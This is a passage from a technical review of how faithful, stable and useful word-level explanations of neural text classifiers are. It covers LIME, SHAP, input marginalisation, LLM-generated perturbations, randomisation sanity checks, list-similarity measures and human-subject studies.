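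Unfamiliar text can also make a model too confident. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a text as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example, a model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the only word left in the question was "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

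On average, the reading-comprehension questions shrank to 2.3 words, and the second sentences in SNLI's sentence pairs shrank to 1.5. People scored 32 out of 100 on reading comprehension with the shortened questions, compared with 81 with the full ones. Asked to choose between the shortened questions and randomly chosen words, they picked the shortened questions only 54% of the time. The models still had the whole paragraph or the whole first sentence as input, but Feng and colleagues found similar results in sentiment analysis, where there is no second text.

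They also trained the models to be uncertain about such leftovers. Accuracy on whole texts barely changed (from 85.71% to 85.72% on SNLI), but the shortened reading-comprehension questions now kept 5.0 words on average, and a question previously cut to "did" was now cut to "spend Astor money on ?". The models before and after this training resemble classifiers A and B, since they were about equally good on whole texts but behaved differently on fragments.

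In a simulation from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), changing a model only where data were rare drastically changed its Shapley values.

### The response to a fragment is still a fact about the model

The usual reply is that the classifier did return those outputs, and Hase and colleagues concede this. If a trained model's confidence falls when a word is missing, the missing word certainly caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on fragments means asking about a different model.

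A model's response to a text with missing words can also reveal a real fault in the model. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described the practice grounds of two teams. Deleting "Broncos" made the question unanswerable, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. Leave-one-out deletion would therefore not highlight "Broncos", which Feng and colleagues blame on the model rather than the method.

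Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to treat missing features depends on the question. They compared two ways of computing Shapley values. The first, which they call true to the model, fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it can create impossible combinations, but it credits only features that the model uses. The second, which they call true to the data, fills in values that are likely given the known features. It can credit a feature that the model never receives. In one case, body mass index got part of the credit for a model's predictions of death only because it was correlated with the model's actual inputs.

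Each approach did better in one of Chen and colleagues' two experiments. In one, they ranked the features of loan applicants and changed up to ten of them in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking was true to the model. In the other, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they found more of the 40 when the ranking was true to the data. They recommend being true to the model in most applications, because people usually want to understand the model itself.

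However, their experiments used linear models, which makes the reply look stronger than it is for neural classifiers. In a linear model, a feature has the same effect on the score whatever the other features are, so its measured effect is the same on an impossible input as on a realistic one. Classifier B shows how a neural network can differ. Deleting "like" lowers its output by only 0.05, but replacing "like" with "hate" lowers it by 0.90.

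LIME's weights are therefore good evidence of how a classifier responds when words are deleted, including how it will treat truncated messages and whether someone could change its prediction by leaving out a word. They are weaker evidence of why it gave the whole review its label, or what label it would have given if the reviewer had chosen a different word.

Hase and colleagues also argue that people take an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. But a model learns little from its training data about how to treat fragments, so random starting weights and the designer's settings can influence the explanation. Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The explanation of every word therefore depends on the model's output for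 that one input.

It is unclear how much of a classifier's behaviour on ordinary fragments is accidental in this way. Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI texts to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the first network 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. That much agreement suggests both networks learned their responses from the data.

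*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a prompted language model may refuse the task when the input is unnatural, and that it may ignore the text and answer from prior knowledge. A refusal gives LIME no information about which label a word supports. If the model answers from prior knowledge, however, deletion gives the right result, because the prediction stays the same, which counts against any explanation that credits the deleted words.

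### Mask tokens and adjusted classifiers

The easiest remedy is to replace each missing word with the mask token. BERT learned to handle this token in pre-training by predicting masked words, although an ordinary classifier's own training does not include it. Hase and colleagues recommend mask tokens or blocked attention for classifiers that have not been trained on texts with missing words. LIME users can choose the mask token through the placeholder setting of the text wrapper in DIANNA's *lime_text*.

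Training on incomplete texts is more effective. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a second copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. With enough such examples, a classifier's output for a fragment should approach the share of each label among texts containing those words. This is a sensible meaning for a prediction from incomplete text, but the explanations then describe a new classifier instead of the original one.

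*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adjusts the model's outputs on inputs with parts removed, without retraining the whole model. It fits either one adjustment for all such inputs or a separate one for each removal rate. With this adjustment, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores. However, sufficiency is calculated from the probabilities that the adjustment changes, so better scores alone are not evidence that the keywords improved.

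### Sampling replacements from a language model

Another approach is to replace a missing word with words that could plausibly have been there. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, have BERT suggest replacements, run the classifier on each resulting text, and average the outputs:

*p(y | x without word i) = Σ p(w | the rest of x) · p(y | x with w in place of word i)*

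The sum is over the candidate words *w*, so likely replacements count the most. The original word's weight is how much the label's log-odds, *log₂(p / (1 − p))*, fall from the original text to this average.

If BERT gives "like" a probability of 0.4, "saw" 0.4 and "hate" 0.2 for the blank in "I ___ this movie", the average probability of "positive" is 0.59, and the weight of "like" is 4.25 − 0.53 = 3.72. This weight is the same for classifiers A and B because neither has to process "I this movie".

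In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with an empty padding token lowered this to 0.890, as if the comma mattered. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affected the weighted average.

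The method takes a lot of computation. BERT has 30,522 possible tokens, and even after discarding those with a probability below 0.00001, Kim and colleagues needed an average of 791 replacements per word. A sentence of 20 words would take nearly 16,000 runs of the classifier, about three times as many as LIME uses.

Kim and colleagues reported that their method found important words more accurately than replacing words with a fixed token. Their test replaced the top-ranked words using BERT and measured how quickly the label's probability fell. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on SST-2, but added plain leave-one-out deletion and a test that deletes the words. Lower scores are better:

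| Test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top words using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Delete the top words | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method did best on the test that altered texts the way that method does. Retraining tests gave no reason to prefer input marginalisation either. After the top 10% of words were removed from every text, retrained classifiers were 74.6% accurate when deletion had chosen the words and 76.2% accurate when marginalisation had. The lower accuracy means that deletion had found slightly more important words. The two methods did not differ significantly in the other five retraining comparisons.

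Pham and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, deleting a single word does little damage, so there was little to repair. Second, a word that BERT can easily guess gets a weight near zero however the classifier uses it. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average consists almost entirely of the original text. If BERT gave "like" a probability of 0.98 in the example above, and "saw" and "hate" 0.01 each, the weight of "like" would fall from 3.72 to 0.37 without any change to the classifier.

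A low weight for "hot" would be reasonable as a measure of how much the word adds to what the rest of the sentence already implies, but it is wrong as an indication of whether the classifier used the word.

Replacing the removed words could help LIME more, since it removes many words at once. Pham and colleagues made a version in which BERT fills every gap with its most likely word. This version did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME in retraining tests, but slightly worse at matching words that people had marked as important in SST (F1 of 0.557 against 0.568).

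A weakness of this version is that BERT may restore the original word, as it did about half the time when a single word was missing from an SST sentence. The surrogate then treats the word as absent although the classifier's input contained it, which would push the word's weight towards zero.

Using one opaque model to explain another may also be a problem. Cai, Zimek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* that neural text generators are hard to inspect, and propose choosing the edits by explicit probabilities instead.

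### Free paraphrase and controlled infilling

Large language models can rewrite a whole sentence fluently. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate LIME's perturbed texts, guided by the classifier's outputs so that the texts cover all the labels. The texts may contain words that were not in the original, and the method can also return the edits that would do most to change the prediction. A related chapter by the same researchers, *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), reports better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than well-known competitors.

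Free paraphrase makes it hard to tell how much each word contributed to a prediction. If "I like this movie" becomes "What a dreadful film", every word has changed, and any of the changes could have lowered the probability of "positive". A linear surrogate can separate the effects of two words only if some of the texts keep one and drop the other.

*LIME-LLM* was designed to avoid this problem by controlling which words change. For each text, it works as follows:

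1. It draws 20 different patterns of words to keep and words to replace, and tends to replace words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, writes exactly one text for each pattern. It must keep the chosen words unchanged and fill the gaps fluently.
3. For ten of the texts, the instruction is to preserve the predicted label. For the other ten, it is to push the prediction towards a different label, without using synonyms of the important words it replaces.
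4. The classifier runs on all 20 texts, and a linear surrogate is fitted to its outputs. The proximity weight is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and the other on sentence vectors.

A single request to the language model produces all 20 texts. Explaining 150 texts took 150 requests and 58 minutes, compared with 3,550 requests and 11 hours for LLiMe.

A sentence with 20 distinct words needs 20 weights and a constant. Twenty texts are too few to determine these 21 values, so some of the ranking may reflect the penalty on large or numerous weights rather than the classifier.

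### LIME-LLM's results

The evaluation used 50 texts each from SST-2, CoLA and the hate-speech collection HateXplain. The classifier had labelled all 150 correctly, so the results don't cover explanations of its mistakes. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the words that people had marked as important, measured by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes words in groups.

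| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 was only 0.016, measured on 50 sentences. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the precision of the top-ranked words, Integrated Gradients did better on SST-2 (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly better on HateXplain. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its results on that dataset are hard to interpret.

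The score measures only plausibility, and the human judgements for SST-2 and CoLA were not fully independent of language models. According to *LIME-LLM*'s appendix, a language model first proposed the important words in these two collections, and two people then checked them. The most reliable model at this task was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier relative of the model that wrote LIME-LLM's perturbed texts. The two models may tend to pick out the same words as important. This cannot explain the result on HateXplain, where people marked the words themselves.

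LIME-LLM's scores also changed when a different language model wrote the altered texts, even with the same classifier and the same original texts. With GPT-4.1, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from about 0.63 to 0.55 on HateXplain, below Integrated Gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 on SST-2 and 0.659 on HateXplain. The explanations therefore depend on the language model as well as the classifier.

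### A label in the sampling

Ordinary LIME uses the label only to fit the surrogate, but LIME-LLM also uses it to write the texts, by telling the language model which prediction to preserve or reach. Explaining another label would therefore require different texts, and a word's weights across the labels would no longer have to add up to zero.

This could produce sensible keywords with little help from the classifier. Consider four perturbed versions of "I like this movie":

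| Replaced word | Requested label | Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "like" | Negative | "I hate this movie" | 0.05 |
| "I" | Positive | "We like this movie" | 0.95 |
| "this" | Positive | "I like the movie" | 0.95 |
| "movie" | Positive | "I like this song" | 0.95 |

A surrogate with a weight of 0.90 for "like" and zero for the other words fits these outputs exactly. But if the last column held the requested labels instead, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, "like" would still rank first, with a weight of 1. The ranking follows from which word the language model replaced to reverse the sentiment, and any classifier that judged these four easy sentences correctly would produce the same ranking.

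The classifier still matters in this design. If the classifier ignored "hate" and still returned 0.95, "like" would lose its weight. Such failures may be common. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) reports that texts written by language models to change a BERT classifier's output read naturally but often left the output unchanged.

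To measure how much the classifier contributes, researchers could fit the surrogate to the requested labels without running the classifier, then score the resulting keywords. If this control also scored about 0.68 on SST-2, the original score would mostly reflect the language model's knowledge of sentiment. Planting a shortcut in the classifier would be a better test, because knowledge of sentiment would not reveal the planted word.

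### Why plain LIME scored below chance

*LIME-LLM* reports gains over ordinary LIME of 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. The CoLA gain is so large largely because LIME scored only 0.255 there. The paper attributes this low score to broken sentences, which it says provide no signal about acceptability. But with no signal, LIME should have scored about 0.5. Its score varied by only about 0.002 over 30 runs, so LIME was consistently ranking the marked words near the bottom.

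Deleting words can damage a sentence, which could in principle have this effect. Removing the wrong verb form from "The girls likes cake" leaves "The girls cake", which the classifier may rate as even less acceptable. The verb would then count against "unacceptable", even though people marked it. But Partition SHAP also removes words, and it scored 0.544 on the same sentences.

The other possibility is that LIME explained the wrong label and so reversed the signs of its weights. This guess fits the scores on CoLA, SST-2 and HateXplain. The HateXplain test included only hateful and offensive posts. If the classifier numbered its labels alphabetically from 0, the lime package's default label was "normal", so slurs would get negative weights and rank last. With three labels the reversal would be only partial, which is consistent with the HateXplain score of 0.336 being closer to chance than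 the CoLA score.

*LIME-LLM* does not state which label LIME explained, so this is only a possibility. The bandwidth is also uncertain. The paper gives LIME's default as 0.75, but DIANNA uses 25 for text, as the lime package does. The 0.75 appears in LIME's code for tables, *lime tabular*, which multiplies it by the square root of the number of columns. At a bandwidth of 0.75, a 20-word text with one word deleted would have a proximity weight of about 0.003, and texts missing more words would count for almost nothing. If the experiment really used that setting, texts missing many words had almost no influence on LIME's keywords and cannot explain its low scores.

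## Whether explanations change with the model and stay the same otherwise

Researchers can also test an explanation method without knowing which explanation is correct, by comparing its explanations with each other. The explanation of why a classifier labels a review positive should change if someone retrains the classifier to give that label for different reasons, but it should stay the same if someone runs the method again on the same classifier.

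### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first requirement on image classifiers. They studied methods that produce saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a prediction. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. A random network has learned nothing, so its maps should look different from the trained network's.

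In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Shuffling destroys any relationship between images and labels, so the network could only guess on new images. If a method explains a CT scan the same way whether the model was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Simple gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that ignores negative gradients, failed, and its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. The maps had looked convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

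Integrated Gradients ranked pixels similarly by size alone after randomisation, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The same pixels still stood out, but whether each counted for or against the label no longer matched the earlier explanation.

A failure may also reflect the images more than the method. In an image with a single object, almost any method will highlight that object, so the maps will look alike. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

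### Randomisation tests on text

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared explanations from four transformers on four text datasets, using Kernel SHAP, which is close to LIME, and three gradient-based methods. They compared each trained classifier with another trained the same way from different random starting weights, and with an untrained version. The untrained version kept the encoder, which computes the token vectors, and had random weights only in its last layers.

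For each pair of explanations, they took the top quarter of the tokens from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. The table shows the average overlap:

| Method | Trained classifier and its twin | Trained and untrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |

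Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. An overlap of 65% means that two ten-word lists share about eight words, and 29% means four or five. SHAP's explanations therefore changed a good deal when an untrained classifier replaced the trained one, while plain gradients gave explanations that were as similar between the trained classifier and an untrained one as between the trained classifier and its twin.

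The gradient-based methods may not be as bad as this suggests. Zafar and colleagues measured each token's importance by the length of a vector, which has no sign. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues kept the signs when they tested Integrated Gradients on a BERT sentiment classifier in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). The similarity to the original explanation fell to around zero as soon as they randomised the output layer. They also trained a classifier on shuffled labels, and its explanations looked quite different from the originals, although they judged this by eye.

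SHAP had one exception, RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews, where its overlap was 85% with the untrained classifier but only 50% with the twin. The untrained classifier almost never changed its label, however many words the researchers removed. SHAP can still rank words by tiny changes in probability, and the encoder may have passed on enough information about sentiment for the random layers to respond to the same words. This is a guess, but it shows why randomising only the last layers is a mild test.

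Atanasova and colleagues provide evidence about LIME itself. They measured how highly LIME ranked the words that people had marked as important, first for trained BERT classifiers and then for the same architecture with random weights:

| Texts | Trained | Random weights | Random word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.465 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
| Film reviews | 0.127 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
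| Tweets | 0.745 | 0.570 | 0.573 |

Agreement with people measures plausibility, but the fall to chance level shows that LIME's rankings depended on what the classifier had learned. Pham and colleagues found a similar dependence for input marginalisation, which replaces words using BERT. After they randomised the classifier, 62% of the word weights on SST-2 and 50% on e-SNLI changed sign. About half would change sign if the old and new weights were unrelated.

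### What a pass or a failure shows about the label

Randomisation tests check only whether the keywords change when the model changes, which is one of the three senses in which an explanation can be tied to a label. LIME should pass, since its weights come from the classifier's outputs, but passing shows only that the keywords depend on the classifier in some way, not that the classifier used those words.

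Failures can be more revealing than passes, because they can show which part of a classifier a method does not use. Chen and Ji's similarity method would fail a test that randomised only the output layer, but it would probably pass one that randomised the deeper layers or shuffled the training labels.

Swapping "positive" and "negative" in a classifier's output layer changes the sign of every LIME weight for "positive" but not the ranking of the weights by absolute value, so a test that ignores signs would miss the change.

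Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the untrained classifiers. For BERT on SST-2, the prediction changed after 26% of tokens were removed in SHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. Zafar and colleagues ask how far such scores reflect what a model learned from its data. But even an untrained classifier responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words, so a good deletion score isn't evidence that the classifier has sensible reasons for its predictions.

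### Repeated runs and the number of perturbed texts

LIME samples at random, so its keywords can vary between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that setting a random seed prevents this, but a fixed seed hides the sampling noise without reducing it, because LIME just repeats the same arbitrary sample.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of perturbed texts from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the results with an explanation at the default of 5,000. They used three transformers and three collections:

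| Texts | Average length | Average similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 words | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 words | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | over 200 words | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The average similarity was 16% to 28.5% below a perfect match. Burger and colleagues conclude that longer texts are less stable, but only the IMDB results support this. The symptom descriptions were slightly more stable than the tweets, although they were longer. On IMDB, with fewer than about 4,000 perturbed texts, small changes in that number made a large difference.

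They do not establish what causes the instability. The obvious candidate is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of perturbed texts grows. If the surrogate's output typically differs from the classifier's by 0.2, the typical random error in a word's weight is at least 0.006 with 5,000 texts. This hardly matters for a word with a weight of 0.2, but a long review may contain dozens of words whose weights differ by less than 0.01, and chance largely determines their order.

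Reducing the error to a third takes about ten times as many perturbed texts. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) made roughly that increase to explain a classifier of pathology reports up to 3,000 tokens long. With 5,000 perturbed texts, the top 40 words changed from run to run. About 50,000 was close to the minimum for repeatable results, and each explanation then took minutes instead of seconds.

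Another solution is to estimate fewer weights. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) ran Kernel SHAP ten times on each text, scoring either single tokens or whole sentences. The overlap between runs was higher for sentences in all 12 combinations of classifier and collection, by 12 to 67 percentage points. Keeping or removing each sentence in a ten-sentence review gives only 1,024 versions, fewer than the 2,000 or so that SHAP used, so random sampling has little effect on the scores. The drawback is that a highlighted sentence does not show which of its words mattered.

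The largest gap, 67 points for RoBERTa on IMDB, implies that for at least half the reviews the token overlap was at most 33%, so two runs on the same classifier shared no more than half of their top tokens. With that much noise, a low overlap between SHAP's explanations of two classifiers is poor evidence that the classifiers differ. Knab and colleagues describe the same problem for LIME, where an explanation can change because of the text, the sampling or the model, and the user cannot tell which.

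### Measuring the similarity of two lists

A figure such as 82% also depends on how researchers compare keyword lists. Suppose LIME's top five words for the review of the "truly moving experience" are "perfect, moving, truly, art, comfort". A second run gives "perfect, truly, moving, comfort, heal", and a third gives "heal, moving, truly, art, comfort". The table compares both with the first list, using measures from Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*:

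| Measure | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same word in the same position | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.31 |

The Jaccard index is the measure of overlap that Zafar and colleagues used. Each new list shares four words with the first, out of six words in total, so both get 4/6. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved, with a penalty for missing words. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, then the top two, and so on down to the full length *d*:

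*RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(i−1) · overlap(i) + p^d · overlap(d)*, summing over *i* from 1 to *d*

Here *overlap(i)* is the share of the top *i* words that the lists have in common. A lower *p* gives more weight to the top of the list. With *p* at 0.5, the third list scores 0.31 because it lacks "perfect", the most important word. Counting the positions where the lists differ gives the opposite ranking, since the third list differs from the first in only one.

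Burger, Walter and Le call the position count Kendall's tau, but that measure usually counts pairs of words that appear in opposite orders. For the second list, only one of the six pairs of shared words has changed order, so the usual version gives a similarity of 0.83 instead of 0.20.

The choice of similarity measure had a large effect in their experiments. They replaced a few words in each text with near-synonyms, kept the predicted label the same, and counted how often the explanation's similarity to the original explanation fell to 50%. For tweets, this happened 100% of the time with the position count, 88% with the Jaccard index, 40% with rank-biased overlap with *p* at 0.5, and never with a Jaccard index that weights each word by its importance. They attribute the position count's result to noise in LIME. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*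 (2025) also found the position count useless for this purpose and considered rank-biased overlap a good compromise.

A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list suits a user who will read only the first few words. However, none of these measures accounts for synonyms. When "puked" replaced "vomit" in a description of symptoms, it also ranked third in LIME's list, but a measure that matches exact words counts this as one word lost and another gained.

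### What counts as a relevant change

A classifier may have learned to respond to "vomit" and not to "puked". An explanation that changed when one word replaced the other would then be correct, even though the swap seems irrelevant to a reader. An explanation can also correctly stay the same when a change makes the text nearly unreadable. *Out of Order* (2020) shuffled the words of sentences and found many that RoBERTa classifiers still labelled correctly in all five random orders. On most tasks, LIME's weights for such sentences hardly changed, which suggests that the classifiers had made little use of word order in them.

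The second requirement is therefore difficult to test with altered texts, because researchers must already know what is relevant to the classifier, which is what the explanation was meant to show. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and score SHAP by how similar its explanations are for different texts with the same label. They acknowledge that noise in SHAP affects the score. Accurate explanations could also score low, since one review may be positive because of the acting and another because of the plot.

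### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Two classifiers can agree on a prediction for different reasons. If a review contains both "perfect" and "wonderful", one classifier may rely on the first word and the other on the second. Faithful explanations of the two should then differ. Zafar and colleagues expected matching explanations from their twin classifiers and treated differences as a failure of the methods, but also suggested that such redundancy in the text could be a cause. Atanasova and colleagues instead checked whether classifiers with similar internal activations got similar explanations. LIME often did well on this test, particularly for transformers.

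Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 transformers on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. The seed affected the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the last layers, and which neurons training temporarily switched off. They kept only models with similar accuracy, and only texts that all of those models labelled the same way. To explain the predictions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a label's score back through the network and divides it among the tokens. This method involves no random sampling, so any differences between explanations came from the models.

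Loncour and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others'. In the simplest task, every sentence had ten words, and the label depended on whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". All the models were 100% accurate, and their explanations agreed almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the words in the sentences, agreement fell slightly.

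They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence of "John" distinguished the labels. For sentences without "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7. Unrelated explanations would have a correlation of about 0, so the models still had something in common. On average, the words with the most relevance were at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word, none of which had anything to do with the label.

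Consistency also varied between real tasks. The models were 99.8% accurate at separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and about 96% accurate at separating news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest that consistency differed because the abstracts had more distinctive vocabulary, although the texts also differed in length and language. Consistency also differed between the two labels in the news task.

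### Labels marked by missing words

Layer-wise relevance propagation can give relevance only to words in the text, so it cannot show that a word's absence affected the prediction. Deletion has the same limitation. Suppose a classifier gives the label "other" a probability of 0 if a text contains "John" and 1 if it does not. Deleting words from "Today we walked home" never adds "John", so the probability is always 1. LIME's surrogate is then a constant of 1, with a weight of zero for every word.

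Deletion tests cannot detect the problem. The probability stays at 1 whether the listed words are deleted or are the only ones kept, so every list gets a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency of 0. With a real neural classifier, the probabilities would vary slightly, and LIME would rank the words by these incidental variations. The resulting list would look like any other unless the user noticed how small the weights were.

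Labels like this are common. A request to a language model is often labeled "safe" because it contains nothing dangerous, and a review may be labeled "neutral" because it contains no praise or criticism.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied the problem in image classifiers (*What is Missing?*, 2026). A classifier can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout, but an explanation of a setter photograph cannot highlight a snout that is not there. They therefore explain the label "Irish setter" for photographs of other dogs, where the other breed's snout counts against that label.

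The same approach works for LIME. If a user explains the label "other" for "John walked home", the word "John" gets a weight of about −1, which shows that the label depends on the absence of "John". This requires a label-dependent method, because "other" is not the predicted label for that text. The text must also contain "John", so a user who does not suspect that word would have to explain the label for many texts to find it.

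Methods that replace words instead of deleting them could in principle put "John" into the original sentence, but input marginalisation would give such an unlikely name almost no weight.

### Stability without faithfulness

Some instability is evidence of error. If two runs with the same settings give "art" weights of 0.05 and 0.11, at least one is 0.03 or more away from the value LIME would reach with unlimited sampling. But both runs may still correctly rank "perfect" first. If "perfect" and "wonderful" have equal effects, an explanation that lists only the top word may alternate between them, even though either is a fair answer.

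Changing the settings is different because it can change what LIME measures. The weight of "good" in "not good" changed sign with the bandwidth, and both values correctly described the classifier. Differences between the explanations of twin classifiers may be equally correct. In these cases, an explanation that stayed the same would be less faithful.

An explanation method can also easily be stable without being faithful. A method that always listed the first five words of a text would give the same result on every run, with every setting and for every classifier. LIME with a million perturbed texts would be almost as repeatable, but its weights would still describe how the classifier responds to texts with missing words.

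The constant list would fail a randomisation test, but a method can meet both requirements and still give unfaithful explanations. For example, a program could use a classifier's weights as the seed for choosing five words at random. It would return the same list on every run and usually a different one after retraining, but the words would have nothing to do with the prediction. People can also deliberately build models that mislead explanation methods, so a method that passes these tests may still give a stable but wrong explanation of a particular model.

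## Whether keywords help people judge a prediction

An explanation can pass every automatic test and still be no use to the person who reads it. Researchers have therefore set people three kinds of task, and each bears on a different sense in which keywords can be tied to a label:

| Task | What success requires |
|---|---|
| Guess the model's label from the keywords | Readers can work out the label from the words |
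| Predict the model's output on a new or altered text | The keywords depend on how the model behaves |
| Decide whether a prediction is right | Taking the predicted label as input does not make a wrong prediction look right |

Guessing the label is the weakest test, because label leakage alone can produce a perfect score. If an explanation lists only "perfect" for the review that also contains "tedious", everyone will correctly guess "positive", but most will think the classifier was much more confident than its actual 55%. Listing words that a sentiment dictionary associates with the label would score just as well.

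### Guessing the label

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained a small neural network on film reviews and another on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, whether or not they agreed with it. Nguyen included many texts that the networks had misclassified, because workers could guess the label of a correctly classified text just by reading it, without using the highlights.

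The table compares the workers' guesses with AOPC, the deletion score (higher is better):

| Method | AOPC, films | Correct guesses, films | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.01 | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 perturbed texts | 0.21 | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 perturbed texts | 0.24 | 85% | 76% |
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0.24 | 87% | 74% |
| Gradients | 0.24 | 85% | 79% |

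The workers seem to have relied more on the highlighted words than on the reviews. When the film classifier was right, reading the review should have been enough to guess its label, but with ten random words highlighted, they guessed it only 57% of the time. With words highlighted by LIME, using 5,000 perturbed texts, they guessed the label for 90% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones.

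Deletion scores for individual explanations were poor predictors of whether people guessed correctly. For film reviews, the correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed right was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on the true and predicted labels. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, it was −0.16. This is partly because a word can affect a classifier's prediction but mean nothing to a reader. In one film review that the network wrongly labelled positive, the top words included "quentin" and "clint", which it had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed "negative". People can therefore guess wrong from a faithful list or right from an unfaithful one.

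Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, went further and compared nine methods on three tasks. The classifiers were convolutional networks for Amazon reviews (positive or negative) and scientific abstracts (computer science, mathematics or physics). Crowd workers judged the reviews, and graduates and postgraduates in related subjects judged the abstracts. The tasks were:

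- **Guess the label.** People saw three words or phrases, without the text, from a prediction made with over 90% confidence.
- **Pick the better model.** People saw the same text with highlights from a good network and a poor one that had both predicted the same label.
- **Judge an uncertain prediction.** People saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and three words or phrases for the label and three against it. They then guessed the text's true label without seeing the text.

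A confident correct answer scored 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, with the same amounts subtracted for wrong answers. In each task, the networks had misclassified half the texts. The table gives the average scores for reviews and then abstracts:

| Method | Guess the label | Pick the better model | Judge an uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69, 0.70 | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.02, −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (gradients, phrases) | 0.65, 0.53 | 0.07, −0.03 | 0.05, 0.06 |
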